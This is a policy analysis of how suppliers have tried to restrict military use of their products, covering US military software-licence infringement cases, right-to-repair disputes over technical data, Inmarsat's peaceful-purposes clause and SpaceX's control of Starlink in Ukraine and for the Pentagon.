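A software licence can prohibit certain uses, but the US military has broken licence terms on a very large scale. Three companies sued over this and could win only money. Suppliers have restricted the military more effectively by withholding something it needed, such as a repair manual or a diagnostic program.

### Data rights

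Data rights are the buyer's rights to use, copy, change and share the technical data and software behind a product. For products developed for the military, the Pentagon's rules set standard levels of these rights, depending mostly on who paid for the development.

| Level | Usual case | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for everything | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same |
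| Government purpose rights | The government and the company split the cost | Use it freely inside the government and pass it to other companies for government work, but not for commercial work. These usually become unlimited rights after five years |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The company paid for everything | Use it inside the government, but not to manufacture the product, and show it to outsiders only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
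| Restricted rights (software) | The company paid for everything | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, with few chances to share it |

An important exception gives the government unlimited rights in the data it needs to install, operate and maintain a product and to train people on it, no matter who paid. The exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing data, however, and the two sides can disagree about whether the drawing of a bracket needed for a repair counts as maintenance or manufacturing data. The company also has to deliver only the data that the contract orders, so the Pentagon can have unlimited rights in a manual it never received. Business Law Today adds that these rights don't usually extend to upgrades, which is a serious gap for an AI model that needs retraining.

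Commercial software falls outside these levels because it normally comes with the company's customary licence. If a company sells a program by the seat, the Navy gets it by the seat too. Patents have their own rules. *Government Contracts* (Toomey and Zomer, 2024) explains that an American company can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes under a government contract, but the government gets a permanent free licence to use it.

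### Bitmanagement and the Navy

*Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) is the clearest account of what happens when a military goes far beyond what a commercial licence allows. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most money claims against the US government, decided the case.

Bitmanagement makes a program called BS Contact Geo, which the Navy used to show its bases in virtual reality. In 2008 the Navy bought 100 licences, each for one computer. In 2012 the two sides switched to a floating licence, which let the Navy install the program on any number of computers but allowed only 20 people to use it at once. The Navy agreed to enforce the cap with a tracking program called Flexera, which was supposed to count the users and block any beyond the limit.

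In 2013 the US Navy began installing BS Contact Geo, a 3D visualisation program, across the whole organisation, and it eventually made 429,567 copies. Flexera, the licence-tracking software meant to cap the number of simultaneous users, didn't work as intended and never enforced the cap.

Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost at first. The Court of Federal Claims held that the company had given the Navy an implied licence to make the copies. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that there was an implied licence, but held that it depended on the Navy using Flexera to limit the number of users. Because the Navy had not done this, its copying infringed copyright.

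Bitmanagement sought damages of $200 for each copy, or $85,913,400, but the court awarded $154,400, about 36 cents per copy. The judge based the award on the licence the two sides would have agreed on in 2013, just before the infringement began. The Navy's incomplete logs suggested 597 extra users, so the judge allowed $200 for each and added 100 floating licences at $350 each.

The judge also found that the Navy would have had more bargaining power in this hypothetical negotiation. Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half each year, it was selling only a few licences for the program, and potential customers were considering a free alternative. In January 2025 the Federal Circuit upheld the award, holding that the law doesn't require payment for every copy when the parties would have agreed to a price based mainly on use.

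Bitmanagement was partly responsible for the size of the award. The trial judge was attracted to the argument that the Navy should pay for the convenience of having the program ready on nearly half a million computers, but the company never put a price on that convenience. It kept asking for payment per copy and declined to offer other evidence on damages.

The Bitmanagement case offers little guidance on bans on particular uses, because the company did not object to anything the Navy did with the program and hoped that more people would use it. The court could set damages by asking what a bigger licence would have cost. If an AI developer refuses to license its technology for mass surveillance at all, it's hard to see what evidence a court would use to set damages.

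The 2021 ruling also depended on the difference between a condition and a promise. If the use of Flexera had been only a promise, Bitmanagement would have had a claim for breach of contract. Because it was a condition of the licence, breaking it made the copying itself unlawful. A supplier that wants to enforce its usage policy through copyright law would therefore have to write the policy as a condition, and even then copyright law might not apply if the forbidden use involves no extra copying.

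### Apptricity and the Army

Apptricity, a Texas company with about 80 employees, did much better. The Army used its software to track troops and supplies in the Middle East and in the relief effort after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. According to Managing IP's *US government pays $50 million settlement for pirated software*, the Army bought licences for three servers in 2004, at $1.35 million each, and for two more servers and thousands of workstations in 2007.

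TorrentFreak's *U.S. Government Caught Pirating Military Software, Settles For $50 Million* reports that the Army had also installed unlicensed copies on 93 servers and more than 9,000 other devices. Apptricity found out by accident in 2009, when an Army programme director mentioned at a planning event that thousands of devices were running its software. At the usual prices of $1.35 million per server and $5,000 per device, those copies would have cost about $170 million. Fox News put Apptricity's demand at $180 million, Adweek's *US Government Makes $50 Million Payout in Software Piracy Case* at $224 million, and Managing IP at $250 million.

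Apptricity sued the government in February 2012 and settled for $50 million in November 2013. That is a little under a third of the list price, while Bitmanagement got less than a five-hundredth of what it asked for. Settlements come without stated reasons, so the difference is hard to explain with confidence. It probably helped that the Army was relying on Apptricity's software in real operations and had already paid a known price for each server.

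Nobody seems to have thought that the licence should have held the Army back. Breaking Defense (2013) quoted Apptricity's explanation that field commanders "were focused on the mission-critical nature" of the software and on protecting soldiers. The explanation was generous, given that the Army owed Apptricity money, but Breaking Defense pointed out that contractors don't like to upset the Pentagon when it is their only customer.

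### Why can't the owner make the military stop?

A copyright owner can ask a court for an injunction to stop a private company from infringing, but not to stop the US government. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the only remedy when the government infringes a patent or copyright is for the owner to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

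The idea comes from eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for a road if it pays the owner. When the government copies a program without permission, it takes what the Federal Circuit has called "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license", so the owner can dispute the amount of compensation but cannot refuse the license.

Section 1498 also protects contractors, so anyone with a claim over work done for the government with its consent has to sue the United States instead. Congress extended the patent part to contractors in 1918, after the Navy reported that manufacturers were reluctant to take war work for fear of patent suits. Knobbe Martens (2026), a law firm, describes a recent case in which Paul and David Arlton sued AeroVironment, which developed the Ingenuity helicopter NASA flew on Mars, for infringing their patent on a rotary-wing vehicle. In February 2026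 the Federal Circuit upheld the company's immunity because it had done the work for the government and with the government's consent.

The military has a good case for this rule, because without it someone with a patent on one valve could hold up the production of a helicopter during a war. But the rule is a problem for suppliers. If the worst likely result of exceeding a licence is having to pay, years later, roughly what the extra use would have cost, an official has little financial reason to count copies carefully.

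The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) shows how far a government can exceed a software licence. In 2013 the government licensed 4DD's software for 64 processor cores and 50 users, to connect the health records of the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The contractor adapting the software then made thousands of unauthorised copies, and the trial court found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 user seats. The software had tools for detecting overuse, but turning them on would have created a security risk on the government's networks, so 4DD had to trust the government to monitor its own compliance. Anthropic was in much the same position with Claude on classified networks.

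While 4DD and the government were negotiating over the excess copies of its software, a government official ordered the deletion of every copy at a test centre. The trial court later imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions over the destroyed evidence. 4DD asked for more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million.

One argument for the smaller figure is that the contractor's development team had only 60 people. Engineers had created most of the extra seats by cloning virtual computers, and paying full price for each would have meant buying what the trial judge called "over 171,000 seat licenses for nonexistent people".

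In July 2026 the Federal Circuit cancelled the award and sent the case back. It approved the use of an imagined negotiation, but held that the trial judge shouldn't have assumed the negotiators knew the government would later abandon the project. It also struck out $150,000 that the judge had based on the damages for wilful infringement, because section 1498 allows compensation but not punishment. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) suggests that 4DD might get considerably more the second time, but warns software companies that the government often has the advantage in these imagined negotiations. 4DD has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the two sides had twice negotiated real prices, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

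Crowell & Moring concludes from Bitmanagement that suppliers should find reliable ways to track the government's use of their software and enforce limits on it. This is sound advice, but the 4DD case suggests that the Pentagon may not let suppliers follow it.

### Equipment the military can't repair

Section 1498 excuses the government for using what it already has, but doesn't require a company to hand over drawings, passwords or source code.

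Suppose an army vehicle won't start and its screen shows only a fault code. The mechanic needs the manual that explains the code, the program that resets the system and perhaps a spare part. If the manufacturer kept the manual and the program, the vehicle stays where it is until the manufacturer's technician arrives, even if the Army has a good legal argument that it owns the right to the manual.

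Missing rights to technical data have been a problem for the US military for decades. According to Business Law Today, GAO found in 2006 that they had limited the Army's and Air Force's plans for maintaining the C-17, F-22 and C-130J aircraft and an armoured version of the Humvee. Fox News reports that GAO's reviews have found that when contractors alone control repair information, the military ends up in long-term support deals that cost far more than doing the work in-house.

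At an Army convention in 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll held up a fin for the external fuel tank of a Black Hawk helicopter, according to CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench*. The vendor charges $14,000 for a replacement. Driscoll's team had scanned the part, worked out how to make it and printed a prototype in 43 days.

The F-35 fighter is the most expensive case. The Pentagon originally left most of the upkeep to Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, and didn't buy much of the data it would need to do the work itself. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data it already had rights to, what else it needed and what that would cost. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said the original arrangement had created a "perpetual monopoly". (Foreign buyers also lack access to the aircraft's software, which raises separate questions about control.)

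In September 2023, GAO reported that the American F-35 fleet had been able to fly at least one of its missions only about 55% of the time that March, far below the Pentagon's goals. Squadrons couldn't do some repairs themselves because they lacked technical data and training. Repair depots were also behind schedule, with more than 10,000 components waiting, and spare parts were short. Withheld data therefore explains only part of the shortfall, though better access to it would have let squadrons do more repairs.

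### The fight over a right to repair

On 30 April 2025, Hegseth ordered the Army to put right-to-repair provisions in all its new contracts and to seek them in existing ones. The order covered maintenance tools, software and technical data, and required the Army to preserve industry's intellectual property. Like his later memo on "any lawful use" of AI, it couldn't change signed contracts.

Supporters therefore wanted a statute. Both the House and the Senate put repair provisions in their versions of the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Congress removed most of them from the final text after defence companies objected on intellectual property grounds, according to Defense Daily. President Trump signed the law on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Atlantic Council notes that Trump, Pentagon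 officials and members of both parties reportedly supported the provisions. Sources told Fox News that lobbyists had persuaded the leaders of the armed services committees to drop them.

The provisions returned in the bills for fiscal year 2027. The House committee adopted an amendment by Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. National Security Journal (2026) reports that the amendment would give the Pentagon government purpose rights unless the contractor provides evidence against them. Goodlander said the changes would close loopholes that prevent troops from repairing equipment (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026).

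The Senate committee's bill has a similar default, which Defense Daily says applies to noncommercial products. An AI model sold as ordinary commercial software would therefore seem to fall outside that default. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the bill would also make companies share parts and technical data, and let the military hire other firms for repairs in wartime. IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026) adds that the bill would hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming that their data is restricted.

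The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the House version. The repair provisions could easily fail again for reasons unrelated to repair. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees. At the end of that month, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described the balance as one for lawmakers to strike.

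Industry's main argument is that a company that spent its own money on a technology should keep it. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, points out that many of these technologies also have commercial uses. If a company gives the Pentagon its drawings, they may go to a competitor that bids for the repair work without having paid for the research. ITIF calls the proposed legislation "a solution in search of a problem". The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* argues that a law that lets the government distribute companies' intellectual property too freely could drive away new firms, including makers of drones and AI. In *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness*, AIAA, the aerospace engineers' society, accepts the need for better access but wants it narrowly defined.

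The military wants to do its own repairs to save time and money. Troops in combat can't always wait for a technician, and upkeep can make up 70% of a weapon programme's total cost, according to POGO, a watchdog group. POGO cites GAO as reporting that some contractors deliberately bid low on a weapon and make the profit back on maintenance. If so, the Pentagon gets a cheaper weapon in return, and would have to expect higher purchase prices once it could do the repairs itself. That might still be a good trade, since the Pentagon would see the full price before committing.

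The warning about new firms is harder to assess. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says more than 300 small businesses urged Congress to pass the 2026 provisions so they could compete for repair work. But firms that want to repair other companies' equipment may not be the ones that invent it. Robertson (2026) also reports, in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, that some intellectual property scholars think the 2027 bills would leave patents and trade secrets protected.

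*Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair* (Rowe and Kearby, 2026) favours settling access contract by contract, by specifying who may see which information and why. This would suit a company willing to let Army mechanics, but not its competitors, read a manual. It also relies on the Pentagon knowing what it needs when it signs, which it did not know for the F-35.

### Payment later, or no repair today

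The Navy began copying Bitmanagement's software in 2013, and the company's last appeal ended in 2025. 4DD's lawsuit over copying from the same year is still going. A court can award damages for a licence breach, but by then the military has usually finished with the software. Withholding a repair manual works immediately, because the mechanic can't do the repair without it and the manufacturer doesn't have to go to court.

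Withholding technical data is a very crude way to control what a military does. A missing F-35 manual grounds the aircraft whether its next mission is a training flight or an air strike. The manufacturers in these disputes were protecting their revenue and designs, and had no objection to any particular mission. An AI developer could get some of the same power by withholding the tools needed to retrain its model, but this would only stop the Pentagon from changing the model. If the model could already analyse bulk data on Americans, the Pentagon could use it for surveillance without retraining it.

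## How have satellite operators limited military use?

A satellite operator can limit use far more precisely than a manufacturer that withholds a repair manual. Because the operator provides an ongoing service, it can cut off one area or one customer without disconnecting anyone else.

Two operators account for most of the history. Inmarsat, which governments founded in the 1970s, had a rule against warlike use but doesn't seem to have enforced it. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, began with much vaguer rules and, according to Reuters, cut off service to Ukrainian troops during an offensive.

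### Inmarsat's "peaceful purposes"

Inmarsat was set up in 1979 to give ships a satellite link, especially for distress calls and safety warnings. It was part treaty organisation and part business. States signed its convention, and each either invested in the system itself or named a company to do so. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995) gives the membership as 79 states and the private share of ownership as roughly 60%. Auckenthaler was Inmarsat's general counsel, so his paper is good evidence of how its lawyers read its rules.

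The Inmarsat convention required the organization to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", which left room for dispute over whether warships could use its satellites. If "peaceful" means non-military, a navy can't use the system at all, but if it means non-aggressive, a navy can use it for anything short of a war of aggression.

Inmarsat at first let military ships use its system for routine communication, such as a frigate on patrol phoning its base. According to Auckenthaler, a ship involved in an armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes.

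The US Navy interpreted "peaceful" more loosely than Inmarsat did, to include any military activity consistent with the UN Charter. The Charter allows self-defence, so this excluded very little. In 1989 the Navy had a few receive-only terminals to pick up distress signals from American merchant ships. It added more than 50 full terminals because of the 1991 Gulf War, and by 1994 it had over 200, which carried secure calls, logistics messages and news broadcasts. Inmarsat had not enforced its stricter reading by then.

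Auckenthaler reports that by 1995 Inmarsat had loosened its position to allow use by peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the UN Security Council, even if they were fighting. Inmarsat did this by reinterpreting its convention, which was much quicker than amending it. Amendments needed ratification by two-thirds of the member states, and one set had taken four years while another was still waiting after more than six.

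Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use*, argues that naval use of Inmarsat could suggest that its members understood "peaceful" in its "peaceful purposes" clause to mean non-aggressive. He compares Inmarsat with Intelsat, another satellite organisation. Intelsat's agreement barred "military purposes" for certain specialised services but not for ordinary public telecommunications, and governments sent military traffic over the public service. The comparison supports Gantt's argument because it shows that states could write "military" when they meant it. But Inmarsat's own lawyers had read the clause more strictly than the Navy did, and the Navy's practice may show only that nobody stopped it.

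In 1999 the member states turned the business into a company and kept a small body, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), to supervise it. The amended convention, as reproduced in the legal database Edilex, stated the intention that the company would also act exclusively for peaceful purposes. IMSO's *Accord de services publics* (1999), the French text of its agreement with the company, made this a contractual duty.

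The agreement entitled IMSO to seek an injunction if the company neglected the maritime distress service or discriminated between nationalities. It gave IMSO no such right over the peaceful-purposes duty, although IMSO could still use the general dispute procedure. The states evidently gave the distress service higher priority. By 2018 government customers brought in $381 million, or 29% of revenue before central services, according to Inmarsat's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* (2018). Not all of that revenue was military, but it gave the company little reason to question what governments did with their terminals.

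The company's obligations no longer include the peaceful-purposes clause. IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), which replaced the 1999 agreement on 9 September 2025, requires the company to keep the distress service running but omits the clause. In the current convention, as published by IMSO (2024), the peaceful-purposes duty binds IMSO itself, which oversees safety services and has no satellites.

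Inmarsat is a better precedent for banning use for a particular purpose than any of the software cases, in which suppliers objected only to unpaid copies. Navies accepted the service with its peaceful-purposes clause. But states rather than Inmarsat wrote the clause, and it apparently never forced a navy to choose between using Inmarsat and fighting. Inmarsat first relaxed its interpretation of the clause and IMSO later dropped the duty, so the disagreement ended without a ruling.

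### How can Starlink switch a customer off?

Starlink is an internet service that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, provides from thousands of satellites in low orbit. A user needs a subscription and a terminal about the size of a pizza box. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals from SpaceX and donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany. Ukrainian troops use them to talk to commanders, watch drone video and aim artillery.

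SpaceX can control this service in at least four ways. The simplest is geofencing, which means switching a service or device on or off according to where it is. The company's coverage map is divided into hexagonal cells, and when SpaceX turns off a cell, every terminal inside loses service. Geofencing works well along a stable border but badly along a moving front line, because switching a cell on or off affects Ukrainian terminals and those that Russian units have bought or captured alike.

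The second method is to control individual terminals. Each terminal has its own identifier, so the operator can block a particular one or accept only those on an approved list. But to use such a list in a war, the operator has to know who holds each terminal, which SpaceX can't easily find out alone.

SpaceX can also suspend a customer's account or move it to a more expensive plan. This is easy when the customer is the Pentagon, but harder when a hostile army buys terminals through a middleman under someone else's name.

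Finally, the operator can make terminals stop working above a certain speed. A terminal in a trench is stationary and one on a truck moves fairly slowly, while an attack drone may fly at well over 100 km/h. A speed limit therefore lets the operator interfere with attack drones without knowing who owns them, but it also interferes with friendly drones.

All four methods work without the customer's cooperation, as does OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had no such means of control.

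### Crimea, September 2022

People often merge three episodes from Ukraine into one story in which Musk turned off Starlink to stop an attack. The best-known episode concerns Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014.

In September 2022 Ukraine was planning an attack on Russian ships in the Crimean port of Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk reported that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable its coverage there because he feared the attack could lead to nuclear retaliation. After the book came out, Musk denied this, saying that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had rejected a Ukrainian request to extend the service before the attack. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed, according to Reuters.

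On the corrected account, SpaceX refused to provide new service but did not cut off any that Ukraine already had. At a conference in September 2023, Musk also said that because of US sanctions on Crimea, SpaceX couldn't have turned the service on without government approval. If that was the real obstacle, the limit came partly from the US government. But Musk had also said he refused because he didn't want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation of the war.

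The disagreement over Crimea ended with the refusal. Ukraine had no service there to defend and no known contract entitling it to one.

### Kherson, around 30 September 2022

The second episode is more serious, if the Reuters report is accurate. In late September 2022, Ukrainian forces were advancing in the south and east. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson, north of the Black Sea, and parts of Donetsk. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One of the three dated this to 30 September, and the other two to around then.

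The shutdown seems to have badly disrupted Ukrainian operations. Drones watching Russian forces lost contact, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, east of Kherson city. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson city, so the shutdown may have delayed the offensive without changing its outcome. The length of the outage is uncertain. Taras Tymochko, a Ukrainian signals specialist, remembered several hours, while the drone expert Maryna Tsirkun remembered several days.

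SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but didn't identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters. A few months earlier, he had written about switching off Ukraine's service, "We would never do such a thing."

Bajak (2023), in *President Zelenskyy calls out SpaceX chief who says the country has ‘weaponized’*, attributes a rival explanation to Ukrainian officials, who said that their forces had advanced so fast that they entered areas where Starlink was already geofenced to keep Russia from using it. On this account, nobody cut off the Ukrainians, and SpaceX had to update the geofence to reflect their advance.

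Soldiers whose terminals lost connection couldn't have told whether coverage had just been cut or they had reached an existing geofence, so witness accounts from the front don't show which happened. Reuters' three sources contradict the officials by saying that coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's pre-war border with Russia. The sources are anonymous, but they describe the order, the engineer who received it and what employees saw on an internal map. Ukrainian officials also had a good reason not to accuse Musk in public, because their army depended on him. Reuters' account therefore seems more likely, though some units may well have run into older geofences at the same time.

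Why Musk would have given the order is less clear. The three people thought he was worried about Russian nuclear retaliation. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had threatened on 21 September to use nuclear weapons if Russia's "territorial integrity" was at risk, and a former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior American officials shared the concern. Russia had also warned at the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". That might have included SpaceX's satellites, so the company had some right to worry about how an army used them. SpaceX was also paying for part of the service, and Musk put the expected cost at $100 million by the end of 2022.

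These are decent reasons for a company to set limits before troops rely on its service, or to raise its concerns with the governments involved, but much weaker reasons to cut the service without warning during an offensive. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. Even an army that accepts restrictions has to know what they are before it sends people forward, so the buyer's complaint doesn't depend on the view that companies should never restrict military use.

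### What did SpaceX restrict in February 2023?

The third episode involved a public policy on drones but no known blackout. On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement". She told reporters afterwards that SpaceX had worked to restrict such use. "There are things that we can do, and have done," she said, without describing them. Reuters reports that drone attacks were among the activities SpaceX was trying to prevent.

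SpaceX's commercial terms at the time gave Shotwell some support. The company described Starlink in them as not designed or intended for use in weapons, and warned that modifying it for military purposes could bring it under American export controls. Much like the chip makers' disclaimers, this wording covers the product's intended use but does not plainly commit the customer to keeping it off a drone.

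Ukrainian officials reacted with anger and some bafflement. Mykhailo Podolyak, an aide to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that SpaceX had to decide whether it supported Ukraine's right to freedom or Russia's "right" to kill and seize territory. A military official called Shotwell's remarks "strange" because, he said, everyone knew that Ukraine used Starlink in combat. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who had first asked Musk for terminals, was more diplomatic, reporting no problems with the service and calling Musk one of the biggest private donors to Ukraine's future victory.

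It isn't known whether the Kherson shutdown was one of the steps Shotwell had in mind. The effect of her policy is also unclear. By 2025, some Ukrainian sea drones and bomber drones carried Starlink antennas, which operators used to steer the drones and view video of possible targets. Reuters couldn't establish whether this went against SpaceX's wishes. SpaceX may have relaxed the limit, failed to enforce it or agreed to exceptions in private.

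SpaceX's distinction between connecting a headquarters and guiding a bomb was reasonable in principle, but it is hard to apply in practice because the same link carries both a commander's calls and the video that an artillery crew uses to aim. Shotwell accepted use for communications, but much of the communication on a modern battlefield is for targeting.

### The Pentagon's contract of 2023

In October 2022 Musk began looking for someone else to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, writing that SpaceX couldn't fund it indefinitely. The next day he changed his mind and said the company would keep providing it for free. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for the service.

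The Pentagon did not disclose the terms of its deal with SpaceX, but the research firm Quilty Space told Reuters that the Pentagon had an ongoing $537 million agreement with the company for satellite communications in Ukraine. It is unclear whether SpaceX still pays any of the cost. Poland pays separately for about 25,000 Starlink terminals, and by July 2025 it had spent about $89 million on Starlink for Ukraine.

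The New York Times reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was buying 400 to 500 new Starlink terminals under a deal that let it decide where in Ukraine they would work. If so, the Pentagon took over the geofence for a small group of users with sensitive missions and left SpaceX in charge of the rest. These terminals were a tiny share of the tens of thousands in the country, but they may have been the most important.

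The argument over drones ended largely in a paid contract. This was sensible for both sides, since SpaceX stopped giving away a service whose military use it disliked, and Ukraine's service now had a customer in Washington with more bargaining power than Ukraine. But payment alone doesn't guarantee that a service will continue. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, told Reuters that the US government needed "some contractual assurances" that Musk wouldn't cut off its services. She was speaking after Musk, during a quarrel with President Trump, threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, a threat he later withdrew.

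A person familiar with the views of Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, said that Italy needed assurances that nobody could shut Starlink down, and that Musk's word wasn't enough. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, argued for paying for duplicate systems in wartime, so that an army can switch if one fails. Duplicate systems would reduce any supplier's power over the customer, whatever the contract said. But they are expensive, and in 2025 Starlink's nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, compared with SpaceX's 7,900.

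### How did Ukraine and SpaceX block Russian terminals?

SpaceX had no licence to offer Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops in Ukraine used it. At the end of January 2026, Ukraine detected a Russian drone with a Starlink connection over its territory. Such drones fly low and resist jamming, and a distant operator can steer them in real time. Fedorov, by then defence minister, raised the problem with SpaceX.

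The first measure was a speed cap. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* reports a preliminary limit of about 75 km/h, citing the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform. Russian strike drones usually fly faster than that, so they would lose their Starlink connection in flight. The cap could take effect quickly because SpaceX didn't need to know which terminals were Russian.

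The second measure was a whitelist, under which only approved terminals work in Ukraine. Ukraine's cabinet passed a resolution creating the list, and the defence ministry runs it with SpaceX. The ministry's *Countering russian drones* (2026) gives instructions for registering. Civilians take an identity document and their terminals to a local service centre, and businesses apply through the government's online portal. Military units register through DELTA, a military system, so they don't have to queue with everyone else or put their details on a civilian form.

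Unlike in the earlier arrangements, SpaceX still connects and disconnects terminals, but the Ukrainian government decides who is on the list. SpaceX couldn't have compiled the list by itself, because donors, volunteers and soldiers had bought terminals in many countries and passed them around. Ukraine knew much more about who had them but couldn't disconnect any.

On 5 February Russian troops reported mass disruption. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff said that the shutdown had damaged Russian command and led to fewer attacks in some areas. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, went further, saying that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many directions. Both were on the Ukrainian side, and Beskrestnov's claim sounds exaggerated.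 But Russian military bloggers also reported widespread outages, so there is little doubt that the disruption occurred.

The measures also affected Ukraine. Some units lost their connection because nobody had registered their terminals in time. The ministry also said that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, which should interfere with any Ukrainian drone that depends on Starlink. Its instructions are a little confusing on this point, because it also told users they could use verified terminals "without restrictions". Ukraine may have arranged exceptions for its own drones, but it hasn't announced any.

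Sikorski, who had publicly urged Musk in late January to stop the Russians using Starlink, thanked him with the words "Better late than never". His complaint was the reverse of Ukraine's in 2022. A supplier that can cut off an army's service will face complaints both that it has done so too readily and that it hasn't done so readily enough.

The whitelist is limited as a precedent for restricting a military buyer, because the Russian army wasn't SpaceX's customer and had no contract to defend. But it does show that a supplier and a government can share control of a live service during a war, and it took them about a week to set this up.

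### The Taiwan complaint of 2024

SpaceX's disputes with the American military mostly concern Starshield, a version of Starlink for government customers. The Pentagon buys it under a separate 2023 agreement. Starshield terminals can connect both to the ordinary Starlink satellites and to a separate, more secure constellation also called Starshield (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*).

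In February 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to Musk that he understood Starshield to be inactive in and around Taiwan. He believed that the Pentagon's contract required global access, and that SpaceX might be in breach if American forces in Taiwan couldn't use the service. SpaceX replied publicly that it was complying with all its US government contracts and had already told the committee that its information was wrong.

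Both sides may have been describing the facts honestly. A service can be inactive in a place because the customer hasn't asked for it there, or because the operator has no permission to transmit. Taiwan's government told Reuters in 2025 that Starlink had never applied for a licence. A contract for global access may or may not make an exception for such places. Neither Gallagher nor SpaceX published the clause, and Gallagher left Congress in April 2024.

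The complaint therefore ended without a public answer. It did raise a worry that the Ukrainian episodes hadn't, that a supplier might limit service to please another government. Musk's car company, Tesla, has a major factory in China, and Taiwanese officials have said his business interests there concern them. No evidence has emerged that those interests affected Starshield. Taiwan is nevertheless developing its own satellite network, and its officials have talked about a partnership with Amazon.

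### The LUCAS drones

The clearest dispute with the Pentagon began on 28 February 2026, when the United States started bombing Iran. Its weapons included a small drone called LUCAS, which the American company SpektreWorks had copied from Iran's Shahed-136. LUCAS can circle over an area before diving on a target and exploding. Some carry a SpaceX terminal that lets an operator redirect them after launch.

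On 1 March a user on X posted a picture of a LUCAS drone with what looked like a Starlink terminal. Musk replied that using a terminal for weapon systems violates Starlink's commercial terms. He said the rule applied to all users and that such use "is shut down when discovered". He said Starshield was a separate network, which he described as operated by the US government and "not under SpaceX control", as quoted in TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* (2026).

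Musk's post stated a ban much more plainly than Shotwell's 2023 remarks did, but it covered only the commercial service. The Pentagon denied violating its agreement with SpaceX. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the Pentagon was referring to its own contract and Musk to the terms for other customers. A photograph doesn't show which contract covered the drone, since a Starshield terminal can use the ordinary Starlink satellites.

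SpaceX didn't disconnect the drones, as far as anyone has reported. In the days after Musk's post, its executives met Pentagon officials and asked for more money. According to Jeans, they argued that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal while using a higher tier of service worth closer to $25,000. SpaceX thought the drones belonged on its aviation plan because they fly. The Pentagon objected that the plan was for aircraft that stay in service, and that a LUCAS drone uses the connection for minutes or hours.

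Accounts of the fee differ. Dawn's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026), a short version of the same Reuters report, gives the two prices without saying what period they cover. TWZ concludes that the Pentagon pays the $25,000 only once for each drone. Jeans's full report makes clear that the fee is monthly. TWZ is still right in practice, because the Pentagon would not pay for a second month for a drone that blows itself up on its first flight.

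The increase mattered so much because LUCAS drones are meant to be cheap. An extra $20,000 a month is trivial for a crewed aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars, but Jeans reports that the Pentagon had been paying about $30,000 for each drone. With one month's connection, the total would have risen from about $35,000 to about $55,000. That is still far less than the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which TWZ puts at $2 million to $2.5 million.

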